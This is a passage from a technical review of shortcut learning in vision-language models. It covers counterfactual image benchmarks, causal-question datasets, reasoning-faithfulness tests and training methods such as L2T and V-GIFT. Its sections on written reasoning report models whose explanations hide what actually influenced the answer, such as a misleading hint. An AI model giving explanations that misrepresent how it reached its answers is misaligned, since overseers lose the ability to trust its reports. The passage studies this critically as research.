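A second analysis in *NaturalBench* supports this. It compared the probabilities a model gave each answer and moved the cutoff so that the model had to answer differently for the two images. The share of questions with both images correct rose from 38.6% to 86.2% for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, and from 65.0% to 94.0% for GPT-4o. The image had shifted the probabilities in the right direction, but not far enough to overcome a preference for one answer, such as "yes". In the toy plate model, this corresponds to a text term b that is too large for the visual term wx to outweigh. (The adjustment isn't a remedy, because it relies on knowing that the two answers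 differ.)

A model that passes has used the images, but perhaps not the intended part of them, because two separate photos differ in many ways. If the question is whether a man is walking a dog, for example, a park in the background might be enough for the model to answer correctly.

Editing a single image removes most of these extra clues. *CounterCount* (2026) starts from generated images of ordinary things and edits them while keeping the viewpoint, background and lighting the same. For example, it adds two more tails to a cat with one tail. People check the count in each image. The dataset also marks the edited region, so researchers can examine whether a model responds to it.

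### Altered pictures of familiar things

Edited pairs are hardest when general knowledge favors the wrong answer. Vo et al. added a leg to pictures of 91 animals and made small changes to logos, flags, chessboards and game boards. They also used optical illusions and grids with one irregular cell. They asked neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal had.

Five models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. They averaged 17.05% on the test pictures overall and 2.12% on those of animals. Yes/no questions about illusions, where guessing scores 50%, raise the overall average. Without them, it is 11.4%.

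The perfect score on ordinary pictures doesn't show that the models could count, because a model that knows pumas have four legs can answer without counting. The drop on edited pictures could therefore come from relying on knowledge, from poor counting or from both. Vo et al. point out that 75.70% of the answers matched the one that common knowledge suggests. This is weak evidence for relying on knowledge where an edit added or removed a single element, as many did, because a model that miscounts by one would often give the usual number too.

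Two other results make it more likely that the models relied on knowledge. Simple classifiers could recover the number of legs from vision encoders' output with 95.26% accuracy, so the information was still present at that stage. The five main models are proprietary, so the encoders presumably came from open ones. Accuracy also fell by another 2 to 6 points when Vo et al. wrote the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas" above a logo with four stripes, even though the name doesn't make the stripes harder to count.

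People also make mistakes on the test, scoring between about 45% and 96% under a time limit. Open models trained to count averaged 36.02%, about twice the score of the five main models.

Vo et al. found similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok-4. Gemini-3-Flash scored 92% on multiple-choice questions about V-FAT's odd images, which suggests that some later models do much better. However, V-FAT uses different pictures and tasks from Vo et al.

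Failing on altered pictures also doesn't prove that a model lacks the skill. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) reports that directing Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL to a specific part of the image can remove the bias. The models evidently had some ability that they didn't use when asked the ordinary question.

The benefit of examples is less clear. Vo et al. found no benefit from showing models several altered animals with correct counts, and some responses even included objections to the examples' validity. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) is more positive, as its title indicates. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) gave models the original and altered pictures together to compare. This often helped, but some models changed little or relied on their prior knowledge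 even more.

Edited pictures can introduce a new shortcut. If only the altered pictures come from an image generator, a model given examples could learn to give unusual answers whenever a picture looks generated. The in-context learning paper avoids this by regenerating the ordinary examples too. Unambiguous alterations are also hard to produce, because image generators tend to draw familiar forms. When Vo et al. requested an Audi logo with five rings, the generator often drew the usual four.

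### Setting the wording against the answer

A benchmark can also arrange its training data so that a model relying on the wording gets the wrong answer. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) does this for text-only questions about cause and effect.

In one set of events, the monsoon season increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams. The answer to "Will the increase of umbrella sales cause traffic jams during monsoon season?" is therefore "No", while the answer to the companion question, whether the monsoon season will cause both increases, is "Yes". One question goes into the training data and the other into the test, so a model that copies the answer from the most similar training question will be wrong.

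A model could also learn that the answer to one form of question is always "No". To prevent this, half of the sets have a causal structure that reverses both answers. For example, typing practice increases typing speed, and the city's budget week is unrelated to both.

Wang and colleagues tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the answers alone or on written causal steps followed by the answer. The test had 1,000 questions for each causal structure:

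| | One event causes the other two | Chain of three events | Two events cause the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Tuned on answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Tuned on steps and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |

The paper attributes the low scores after answer-only tuning to reliance on similar wording. But a model that relied completely on similar wording would score 0%, and answer-only tuning barely raised or lowered the scores. It seems more likely that the model learned very little.

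Training on written steps helped a lot, though the steps follow a formula. For the monsoon question, the step states that no causal path leads from umbrella sales to traffic jams, and the answer follows almost automatically. The model still has to recognize which events cause which, but it may do that from general knowledge, since the link between monsoons and umbrellas is widely known. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can work out an unfamiliar causal structure.

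The model tuned on steps was also sensitive to irrelevant text. When the researchers inserted the same unrelated passage before the steps in the training data, its accuracy fell by 16 points on average. A variant that gradually dropped the steps from the loss, beginning with the earliest tokens, lost only 9 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to more robust causal reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the unrelated passage came first, so it was the first text dropped from the loss.

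The design would also work for visual instruction tuning. A researcher could train a model on the photo of the white plate and test it on the same photo with the plate edited to blue, reversing the colors for half of the pairs. A model that had learned to base its answer on the scene or the wording would get the test photo wrong.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Geirhos and colleagues ran a small test of transfer with stars and moons. The network had seen both shapes and all four positions in training, but never a star at the top left, and it failed on such unseen combinations. This kind of test is easy with a small network because the researcher controls all of its training data. It is very hard to show that any combination was absent from the training data of a model like Qwen3-VL, which was pretrained on about two trillion tokens.

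A more practical test is whether a model can combine skills that it has shown separately. Chung and colleagues run this test in MathLens. For each problem, they use about seven short questions to check whether the model can extract individual facts from the diagram, such as which angle measures 50°. They also replace the diagram with a full text description, so that the model only has to reason. If the model passes both checks but fails the original problem, they classify the error as specific to combining image and text. As models got better at the separate skills, a growing share of their remaining errors fell into this category.

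Some of these errors may still be visual. The short questions in the examples have two options, so a model that has missed a fact can guess correctly half the time. Chung and colleagues also acknowledge that the short questions leave some things untested, such as finding the relevant lines and points in the diagram.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compose and Fuse*, used much simpler problems to make the facts easy to recognize. They gave the models facts such as "Bob is curious" as text, speech or a small diagram, while the rule "Curious people are purple" was always text. When they spread a chain of facts over all three forms, four open models averaged between 78% and 83%, which was 7 to 13 points lower than when the models received only the deciding fact, in a single form.

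The extra facts in the chain weren't needed for the answer, so they might have distracted the models. But asking the models to list the facts first and reason afterwards restored their performance. Apparently they could list the facts and reason, but had trouble doing both in one pass.

Neither study controlled the models' training data, so both test combination in general and provide little evidence about transfer beyond that data. To test transfer directly, researchers could tune a model on round white, round blue and square white plates, then test it on square blue ones. The untuned model would have to take the same test, since pretraining might have included square blue plates. Even a clear success would show only that the model can combine two properties in a new way, and it might still fail with five.

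### Right answers from wrong rules

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not reflect how they reached the answer. The simplest check is to see whether the reasoning is also correct when the answer is correct.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multimodal In-Context Learning via Inductive-Deductive Reasoning*, used visual puzzles that each follow a hidden rule. They gave each model similar puzzles as examples and asked it to explain its thinking. A panel of three models, which included Gemini-3.1-pro, one of the models being tested, then voted on whether the explanation contained the right rule. These are the results with one example, with the last column calculated from the others:

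| Model | Right answer | Right rule and right answer | Wrong rule but right answer | Success rate when the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 58.5% | 38.9% | 19.6% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.9% | 24.1% | 20.7% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.1% | 23.4% | 19.7% | 26% |
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | 34.5% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.2% | 2.6% | 22.6% | 23% |

Qwen3-VL-8B answered 25.23% of cases correctly but found the right rule in only 2.70%. Nine out of ten of its right answers, or 22.64% of all cases, came with a wrong rule. The paper's text gives this last figure as 25.23%, but its table shows that 25.23% is the model's total accuracy.

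The last column suggests that most of these answers were lucky guesses. Guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, and the models were right about that often when they had the wrong rule. Gemini-3.1-pro did somewhat better, so it may have had partly correct rules or some other clue. An effective hidden shortcut would have produced much higher accuracy.

When a model stated the right rule, it also got the answer right between 87% and 97% of the time. Grading the rule therefore measures a model's ability better than counting right answers does. However, the grades depend on the judges, and a model might apply a rule that it describes badly. Grading the rule also can't show that the model used it to reach the answer.

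### Whether the written steps affect the answer

To find out whether a step matters, a researcher can change it and watch the answer. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, did this with small networks that learned arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. Each training example had a problem, one intermediate step and an answer:

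$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 18 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96$$

The answer is 96 because −1 wraps around to 96. If someone replaces the intermediate result, 18, with 30, a network that works from its written step will answer 11. A network that works from the original problem instead will still answer 96, because its answer doesn't depend on the written step.

With clean training data, a network can answer perfectly whether it uses the reasoning step or ignores it, so the loss is the same either way. The networks learned to use the step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, since using the step leaves one operation to compute instead of two. Simplicity bias encourages shortcuts elsewhere, but here it favored faithful reasoning.

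They then replaced the number in some of the training steps with a random one, but kept the final answers correct. A low rate of errors made little difference. Above a threshold that depended on how reliable the original problems were, the networks began to ignore their steps. At moderate error rates, a single network first learned to use the step, then went through a mixed phase in which it was less certain of its answers, and finally skipped the step.

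These networks had three layers and were trained on one kind of problem, so the thresholds won't carry over to a vision-language model, but the mechanism might. If the written reasoning in a tuning dataset is often wrong while the final answers are right, a model can lower its loss by learning to ignore the reasoning.

A model can also pass this test without using the image. It might write "the plate is white" because most plates are, and then answer "white" based on that step. With images, it also isn't obvious that passing is better than failing. If a researcher changes the step to "the plate is blue" and the model still answers "white" because the photo shows a white plate, the answer is correct even though it is unfaithful to the step.

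### Why a fluent explanation is weak evidence

Supervised tuning trains a model to match both the reasoning and the answer in its examples, but the loss doesn't depend on whether the model used the reasoning to reach the answer. A model can therefore learn to write good explanations and to give good answers as two largely separate skills.

A model may also reach its answer before it writes out the reasoning. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues interrupted the reasoning of 18 vision-language models after each step and measured how likely each answer was at that point. The final answer was often already the most likely one before the first step or soon after it, and later steps mostly raised its probability. On math problems with diagrams, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL models gained little accuracy from the later steps. The versions trained for multi-step reasoning kept improving as they wrote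 more, so their written reasoning seemed to contribute to their answers.

Committing to an answer early isn't necessarily a fault, since a model may solve an easy problem immediately and explain it afterwards. But the explanation then can't be assumed to show how the model reached the answer. For the reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL models, writing out steps helped most when the problem was mostly text, and helped less as more of the problem was presented in the image.

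The experiment with misleading hints shows that an explanation can hide what influenced the answer. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues had another model read the reasoning and judge what that influence was. The instruction-tuned models seldom mentioned the hint, but their short explanations often contradicted the image, which revealed the hint's influence. The reasoning-trained models mentioned the hint more often, so the judge could detect it when instructed to look for a hint. When the judge only had to decide whether the answer came from the text or the image, it often mistook their long, coherent explanations for visual reasoning.

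In real use, where checking matters most, nobody knows in advance which misleading cue to look for, so the longer and better-written explanations were harder to check.

### A difference of degree

One can fairly object that all of this is pattern matching. A network that reads colors correctly has learned a pattern linking pixels to color words, and no experiment shows where matching ends and reasoning begins. The arithmetic networks seem to support this objection, since they went through a phase of partly using their steps and partly skipping them before they skipped them entirely.

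The objection is probably right about the mechanism, but it does not invalidate the tests. They measure how well a rule keeps working as conditions change, and rules vary widely in this. The rule "plates are white" fails on every blue plate, while a rule based on the color in the image works for both white and blue plates and for most colors nobody thought to include. Anyone who relies on the model will notice this difference, whatever they call it. A difference of degree can also grow sharply over a short range, as it did when the arithmetic networks crossed the threshold and stopped using their steps.

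The objection does rule out a plain yes or no answer to whether a model can reason. It is more useful to report the task, the kind of change and the success rate, and to compare that rate with people's. Humans got all four items right in 92.1% of *NaturalBench*'s groups, so they too would fail a test that required a perfect score.

### A test battery

The tests below run from the strongest to the weakest evidence that a model reasons from the image:

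| Test | What a pass makes unlikely | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Tune on chosen combinations, then test edited pairs of held-out ones, with credit only for whole pairs | Answers from wording, answer frequencies or memorized combinations | A rule that works only slightly beyond the training data |
| Edited pairs in which the usual answer is wrong for one image | Answers from wording or general knowledge | A rule that detects signs of editing |
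| Pairs of similar natural photos, with credit only for whole pairs | Answers from wording alone | A rule that uses some other difference between the photos |
| Change a written step and check whether the answer follows | Steps that are only for show | A model that guesses the step from the text |
| Redraw the diagram, reword the question or add a misleading hint | Dependence on one layout or phrase | A model that always gives the same answer |
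| Grade the stated rule as well as the answer | Lucky guesses | A correct explanation that had no effect on the answer |
| Read a fluent explanation of a correct answer | Very little | Almost any shortcut |

Changing a written step would be the first test to run for someone who mainly wants to know whether to trust a model's explanations. Holding out combinations requires control over the tuning data, so usually only the people who train a model can do it. Anyone with access to a finished model can run most of the other tests, though changing a written step also requires a way to make the model continue from edited text.

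## Training on the instruction as well as the response

Training the model to predict the instruction as well as the response may reduce shortcuts if the response-only loss causes them. Using the image can then help the model predict the instruction too.

Two vision-language models from 2024 were trained to ask questions as well as answer them. SQ-LLaVA has a special token that prompts the model to ask a question about the image instead of answering one. LOVA3 adds training tasks in which the model asks questions about an image or assesses whether an answer is correct. When the task is to ask a question, the question is the response, so even a loss computed only on responses includes it.

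Instruction Modelling, also from 2024, was designed for text-only models. It adds no tasks and computes the loss on the instruction as well as the response. It helped most when instructions were long and responses short, or when there were few training examples. Models trained this way had a higher loss on their training data but a lower one on new data, which suggests that they overfitted less. Visual question answering meets the length condition, since "What color is the plate?" is several times longer than "White", but LLaVA-mix-665k, with 665,000 samples, is not a small dataset.

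### The added loss term

Zhou and colleagues, who describe Instruction Modelling as the work closest to theirs, brought the idea to visual instruction tuning. They called their method LIT in the preprint of March 2025, and Zhou and colleagues renamed it L2T (for Learning to Instruct) in the version they presented at the NeurIPS conference that year. The loss for one triplet is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(I \mid V) \;-\; \log p_\theta(A \mid V, I)$$

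The second term is the ordinary response-only loss. The first is the instruction loss. In practice it leaves out the templates, so it is a sum over the set S of instruction tokens that remain:

$$\mathcal{L}_I = -\sum_{i \in S} \log p_\theta(I_i \mid V, I_{<i})$$

The templates stay in the sequence as context, just as the whole instruction does under the response-only loss. The image has to come before the instruction, because a language model predicts each token only from what precedes it.

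In the plate example, the scored part of the instruction is "What color is the plate?" A model without the image might give the word "plate" a probability of 0.001 after "What color is the", since people ask about the color of many things. With the photo, the probability might rise to 0.2, which would lower the loss on that word by 5.3, from 6.9 to 1.6. If half of all plates are white, the image can lower the loss on the answer "White" by at most 0.69 on average. These probabilities are made up, but they show why a question can teach a model more about using the image than its answer does.

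The extra term barely slows training, because L2T computes it from predictions that the model already makes but that standard instruction tuning discards. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.331 training steps per second for LLaVA-1.5 7B with L2T and 0.334 without it.

### Which words to leave out

A model can learn to predict template sentences in the instructions without an image, so Zhou and colleagues leave the most frequent ones out of the instruction loss, along with the role markers and the system message. For LLaVA-mix-665k, they list ten such sentences.

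The list for the larger dataset that trains LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, has dozens of entries, mostly about charts, such as "How many bars are there?" and "Does the chart contain any negative values?" These questions are common, but they still give some information about the image, because only a chart would prompt them. A frequency count can't distinguish a sentence that fits every image from one that fits every chart. Leaving such questions out probably does little harm, since a model needs very little visual skill to recognize a chart.

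L2T applies only to the second stage of training, because the stock caption requests of the first stage contain nothing useful to predict.

### What the new term leaves unchanged

L2T leaves the response term unchanged, along with the bound on how much the image can help predict the answer, so it doesn't penalize the shortcut. It trains the model's vision on the instruction as well and relies on that training to carry over to the answers.

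It could well carry over. In the toy plate model, the model relied on the text route because the color reached the language model too weakly. If predicting questions strengthens the path from the image to the language model, the visual route to the answer should develop faster. But the effect depends on which features the questions need. Predicting "What color is the plate?" rewards the model for detecting a plate, but not for detecting that it is white, since people ask the same question about blue plates.

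A model can also reduce the instruction loss using text alone. Many questions begin with "What color is the" or "How many", and a model can learn these openings from their frequency. When a conversation contains several questions about one image, the earlier questions and answers make the later questions easier to predict. Filtering out templates removes only the most repetitive wording.

### Results on 16 benchmarks

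Zhou and colleagues trained five models with and without the instruction loss and tested them on 16 benchmarks. The models included TinyLLaVA, a small relative of LLaVA-1.5, in two sizes. For each benchmark, they calculated the relative gain, so a rise from 20 to 22 counts as 10%. The first and last columns of results below are theirs, and the middle two follow from their scores:

| Model (size of its language model) | Average gain | Average without RefCOCO | Median gain | General question answering |
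|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA (0.5 billion) | 6.1% | 2.7% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| TinyLLaVA (3 billion) | 6.2% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion) | 5.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion) | 6.9% | 3.0% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (7 billion) | 8.5% | 8.8% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

The scores rose in 67 of the 80 comparisons. That falls short of the preprint's claim of better results on all benchmarks, but is far more than chance would produce if the method did nothing. L2T does seem to help, but it is harder to say how much, or whether it helps by weakening shortcuts.

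For the first four models, a large part of the average gain comes from RefCOCO, used here as a captioning test in which the model describes one region of an image. The 13-billion-parameter model improved from 34.22 to 56.16 on it, a relative gain of 64%. Averaged over 16 benchmarks, that contributes 4 of the 6.9 points. The same absolute improvement produces a larger relative gain when the starting score is low, as it was here.

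A higher captioning score also doesn't necessarily mean better vision. All five captioning benchmarks use CIDEr, which scores a caption by the words and phrases it shares with captions written by people. A model can lose points for a caption of the wrong length or style, even if it has identified everything in the picture. Most of the responses in LLaVA-mix-665k are short answers, so a model that also practices writing questions might score higher because it keeps its ability to write phrases longer than a word or two.

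LLaVA-NeXT shows a similar pattern on ordinary captions. It scored 99.96 on COCO captions with standard training, well below the 110.38 of the older LLaVA-1.5 7B, and 139.21 with L2T. LLaVA-NeXT is unlikely to be worse than the older model at recognizing what is in a photo, so standard tuning probably changed how it writes captions. Zhou and colleagues partly agree, since one of their two explanations for the captioning gains is that L2T preserves skills from the first training stage. They also warn that LLaVA-NeXT's training script isn't fully public, so their version may differ from the original. COCO and NoCaps, another captioning benchmark, account for half of LLaVA-NeXT's average gain.

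### Reading text in images

The second-largest improvements were on charts, documents and other images with text. The average gain across these benchmarks ranged from 3.9% to 8.8%, and every model improved by at least 5% on DocVQA, which asks questions about scanned documents. Reading a document requires the image, so these gains are better evidence of visual learning than the captioning scores.

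The instruction loss may have taught reading directly. Many TextCaps instructions list words that software detected in the image, under the heading "Reference OCR token". L2T removes the heading and computes the loss on the words. The model therefore has to predict the words from the photo, a reading exercise that the response-only loss doesn't include. Zhou and colleagues give this as the reason for the gains.

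The improvement in reading may be real but have little to do with shortcuts. A model that couldn't read a word before L2T wasn't necessarily guessing from the question. Running L2T again without scoring the detected words would show how much of the gain depends on them.

### Question answering

The smallest gains are on general visual question answering benchmarks, which include VQAv2 and GQA. The 13-billion-parameter model gained 0.2% on them on average. One might expect a remedy for shortcuts to have its clearest effect on these benchmarks, because researchers have found many links between the wording of their questions and the answers.

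That isn't strong evidence against L2T either. VQAv2 has similar answer frequencies in training and testing, so a model that stopped relying on them might score the same or even lower. VQA-CP would be more informative because its common answers differ between training and testing.

MMStar is more useful here because its designers filtered out questions that models could answer without the image. All five models improved on it, by 0.4 to 1.7 points. If L2T had no effect, all five would improve about 3% of the time. The gains are small, but they are the best sign in the main results that the models use images better.

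### Which instructions are worth learning

Two further experiments used TinyLLaVA with the 0.5-billion-parameter language model. The first varied how much of the instruction the loss covered. The average covers eight benchmarks, some of them in a reduced version, and the last column is calculated from the individual scores:

| What the instruction loss covers | Average gain | Average without RefCOCO |
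|---|---|---|
| The whole instruction, with all templates | 6% | 2.5% |
| Everything except system templates | 9% | 3.0% |
| Everything except system and task templates | 11% | 4.0% |

(The scores in the last row average 10.5%, slightly below the published 11%.) The order is the same with or without RefCOCO, which supports the idea that training on templates is wasteful. The basic method works without filtering, though less well.

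The differences between the rows are small compared with the noise in these tests. L2T raised the model's score by 2.3 points on the reduced version of VQAv2, from 64.02 to 66.34, but by only 0.04 points on the full test. A reduced test can therefore be off by about two points, and the preprint gives no range across repeated training runs.

The second experiment used one type of data for most of the tuning, with 10% of the other types mixed in. It had four test benchmarks, and the last two columns are again calculated from the scores:

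| Main type of tuning data | Average gain | Gain on RefCOCO | Average gain on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with short answers | 21% | 75% | 3.1% |
| Conversations and descriptions written by GPT-4 | 10% | 35% | 1.7% |
| Captions | 5% | 5% | 5.0% |
| Multiple choice | 3% | 24% | −3.3% |
| Grounding | 0% | 6% | −1.9% |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the pattern to the quality of the instructions. They argue that questions contain a lot of information about the image, while grounding instructions consist of fixed wording and nearly random coordinates. This is true of instructions that give coordinates and ask for a description. The others give a description and ask for coordinates, so they do describe the image. L2T still produced no average gain from this data.

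RefCOCO matters here too, providing about 19 of the 21 points gained with question-answering data, while the score on VQAv2 fell from 63.26 to 62.28. On the other three benchmarks, captions gave the largest gain, even though L2T removes the templated caption request and leaves mostly the list of words detected in the image. This again suggests that reading practice explains the gain, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only three benchmarks and a single run per setting.

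The large RefCOCO gain from short-answer data also fits the writing-style explanation. Short answers give a model almost no practice at writing descriptions, so practice at writing questions should help it most. The gain was only 6% with grounding data, which already contain region descriptions as responses. Checking the length of the descriptions each model wrote would be an easy way to test this explanation.

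Zhou and colleagues also varied the amount of tuning data. The average gain was 5.9% with 40% of the data, 13.0% with 60% and 9.3% with 80%. They take this as a sign that L2T benefits from more data, but the gain rises and then falls, so there is no clear trend.

### Less guessing or better vision

The most direct evidence about shortcuts is the 9% rise in the visual contribution, which compares the log-probability of the right response when the model is given the image with its log-probability when the model is given random noise instead. Zhou and colleagues measured it only for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, on VQAv2 training questions and DocVQA test questions.

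A rise of this size could come entirely from the model answering worse with noise, without answering any better with the image. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 with the image and 0.30 with noise, so the visual contribution is log(0.60/0.30), or 0.69. If the probability with noise falls to 0.28 and the probability with the image stays at 0.60, the visual contribution rises to about 0.76, an increase of roughly 10%.

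The response losses are comparable between the two methods because they cover only the response. On the VQAv2 training data, L2T's loss was slightly higher, so it gave the right responses slightly lower probabilities when it had the image. If its visual contribution rose on these same questions, its probabilities with noise must have fallen even more, which would mean that the model got worse at answering without the image and no better at answering with it.

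That may be good, because a model that has learned the answer frequencies less well has a weaker language prior and more to gain from the image. But the noise could simply disrupt the L2T model more, because it has learned to predict questions that fit the picture.

On DocVQA, L2T had a lower response loss than the standard model, so it did improve at answering with the image. Because DocVQA questions are hard to answer without the document, the improvement probably comes more from better reading than from less guessing.

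Zhou and colleagues interpret the two losses together as a sign of less overfitting. The usual test for overfitting would use new questions from VQAv2. DocVQA is a different kind of data, so a lower loss there shows better transfer, which is closer to what a remedy for shortcuts should achieve. Each model also went through the data only once, which limits overfitting, though language models can memorize some examples in one pass. Instruction Modelling produced the same pattern of losses in models that had no images, so the pattern isn't specific to vision.

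None of these experiments used counterfactual pairs, so they don't show whether L2T makes a model more likely to change its answer when the plate changes color. The preprint includes examples in which the L2T model resists a misleading instruction or reads a handwritten word that the standard model misses. In another example, the question is which buttons control the stove in a picture. The L2T model says to use the buttons on the control panel, which is typically on the front or side, an answer that would be true of almost any modern stove.

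### Effects on hallucination

Zhou and colleagues tested whether training on people's questions encourages a model to answer "yes", since it might learn that people rarely ask about things that aren't there. They found no such effect in LLaVA-1.5 7B on POPE's yes/no questions. Accuracy rose from 85.17% to 85.60% on the hardest set of questions and from 87.30% to 87.90% on a second set, and was unchanged on the third.

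They also had the model describe 500 photos and counted the descriptions that mentioned at least one object that wasn't there. The share fell from 48.6% to 46.2%, a difference of 12 descriptions. Shorter descriptions have fewer opportunities for such errors, and the comparison doesn't control for length.

The largest change was on MMHAL-Bench, where GPT-4 grades the responses and the share with a hallucination fell from 68% to 53%. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so this is a difference of about 14 responses. Scores for counting questions got worse. All of these results point to slightly fewer hallucinations, but a model can hallucinate less for many reasons, such as better reading or more cautious descriptions.

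### How much weight to give each part

Both the response-only loss and L2T are special cases of a loss with two adjustable weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = -w_I \log p_\theta(I \mid V) - w_A \log p_\theta(A \mid V, I)$$

The response-only loss sets $w_I$ to 0 and $w_A$ to 1, and L2T sets both to 1. Neither choice is obviously the best. Weighted Instruction Tuning, a 2025 method for text-only models, varies the weights on the prompt and the response separately. In its original experiments, the usual response-only setting was never the best of those tried.

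This makes L2T's gains more believable, since the standard loss seems to be a poor choice in general. It also weakens the case that the gains come from reducing visual shortcuts. A text-only model has no image to ignore, so any improvement from reweighting must have another cause, which could also contribute to L2T's gains.

Some of L2T's gains may come from lowering the weight of the response as a side effect. If the training code averages the loss over all scored tokens, adding six question tokens to a two-token answer reduces the answer's share of the loss from 100% to 25%. The model would then fit the training answers less closely, as the slightly higher response loss on VQAv2 suggests. A control with a lower response weight and no instruction loss would show whether this alone produces some of the gains.

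Another control would put the image after the question, so that the model would predict the question without the image but still have it when predicting the answer. If the gains remained, they would have come from practice with the text of the questions. If they disappeared, that would be good evidence that L2T works by training the model's vision.

The size of the effect in current models is also uncertain. All five models that Zhou and colleagues tested use language models with at most 13 billion parameters and train on the LLaVA datasets. A model like Qwen3-VL has had far more visual training before instruction tuning begins, so it might learn only a little more from the questions in a tuning set, although it could still learn the set's answer frequencies.

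## Changing the training data or the reward

L2T adds a loss term but does not change the training data, so a model can still learn any link between a question's wording and its answer. Other methods change the data to break such links, or train the model to maximize a reward instead of imitating example responses.

### Adding tasks that text can't solve

*V-GIFT* keeps the response-only loss and adds a few examples whose answers the model can't predict from the text alone. Picture rotation is one of its three tasks. In another, software converts a photo to grayscale and marks several points on it, and the model has to match each point to its original color from a shuffled list. In the third, the model gets two pictures of the same object, with a point marked in one, and has to choose the matching point from three candidates in the other.

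Software shuffles the options, so knowing the answer frequencies doesn't help. But once the model recognizes an object, general knowledge can still help it guess the color, since a banana that appears gray was probably yellow. The color task therefore requires the image, but it also rewards the kind of expectation that leads a model to call a blue plate white.

These are the average scores on four benchmarks that emphasize vision (CV-Bench 2D, POPE, MMStar and BLINK):

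| Model | Standard tuning | With the added tasks | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna 7B | 53.6 | 54.5 | 0.34 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with Qwen2.5 7B | 57.8 | 58.7 | 0.64 |
| OneVision-1.5 4B | 65.7 | 66.9 | 0.25 |

Eleven of the twelve individual scores rose, though several gains were smaller than the variation between runs. The clearest gain was OneVision's, from 48.8 to 52.5 on BLINK. Giving OneVision the same amount of extra training on ordinary instructions left its average at 65.6, so longer training doesn't explain the gain.

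The added tasks helped only when mixed into instruction tuning. Training LLaVA-1.5 with Qwen2.5 on them beforehand left its average at about the original level. Training on them afterwards apparently made the model lose its ability to answer ordinary questions. Its average fell to 39.9, and its score on POPE's yes/no questions fell to 50.2, no better than guessing.

*V-GIFT* also made rotation examples from crops of a single picture. These raised the average from 57.8 to 58.4, compared with 58.2 for examples made from many photos, but both gains are within the variation between runs. If the gain from one picture is real, it suggests that the task makes the model use its vision more, since one picture contains little new visual knowledge.

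Direct tests of language priors show much less improvement. TVI, a score that is higher when a model relies less on such priors, rose by about 10% on CV-Bench 2D but by only 0.3% on MMStar. VLind-Bench tests whether a model can overcome common sense and language priors, and OneVision's two scores on it rose from 58.2 to 58.5 and from 43.0 to 43.6. The small gains aren't surprising, because the original questions make up more than 90% of the training data and keep the same answer frequencies.

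### Training with misleading text and irrelevant images

Cai and colleagues target a different cue, namely irrelevant material that comes with a question. They train on multiple-choice questions that need only the image, questions that need only the text, and ordinary visual questions. Their method has three parts:

1. Add perturbed copies. An image question gets unrelated facts or a false statement linking the image to a wrong option. A text question gets an irrelevant photo or a blank canvas. The correct answer stays the same.
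2. Search for worse perturbations. The training code makes small changes to the internal vectors of the irrelevant input, following the gradient that raises the loss, and trains the model to answer correctly anyway.
3. Penalize inconsistency. An extra loss term measures how far the model's output probabilities for the original and the perturbed question differ.

Adding the copies changes only the data, but the full method also changes the loss:

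$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{response}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}$$

The last two terms turn out to matter. The table shows the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 7B at naming what is in a photo. Training included Caltech-101 but not Food-101, and it included misleading statements but not the scanned text used in the last column:

| Further training | Caltech-101 | With the most harmful text | Food-101 | With unrelated scanned text |
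|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0 | 57.4 | 90.2 | 83.6 |
| Perturbed copies only | 98.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.5 |
| Full method | 99.3 | 99.0 | 92.1 | 89.5 |

With perturbed copies alone, the model learned to ignore the kinds of text it was trained on but got no better at ignoring scanned text on new photos. The full method closed more than half of that gap. Further standard tuning, on ordinary visual questions alone, made this model easier to mislead, lowering its score with harmful text from 57.4 to 46.3.

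Before any of this training, scanned text lowered the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on Food-101 by only 0.4 points, but attaching an unrelated screenshot to OpenBookQA's text questions lowered its accuracy from 85.9% to 69.3%. After the full training, it scored 90.7% on OpenBookQA with the screenshot attached.

These are invariance tests, and they are more informative than most because the text often points to a wrong answer. A model that still names 99% of the photos correctly must be using the image. But the training teaches a model to ignore added distractions, so it may do little to stop the model from guessing based on the question itself, since a question like "What color is the plate?" contains no distraction to ignore.

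### Removing clues from multiple-choice questions

Language models now write many multiple-choice questions for training, and the wording of the options can reveal the answer. Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*, examined this in driving questions at Zoox, a self-driving car company. A model tuned on such questions scored 66.9 percentage points above chance without visual input. If each question had four options, that would be about 92% accuracy.

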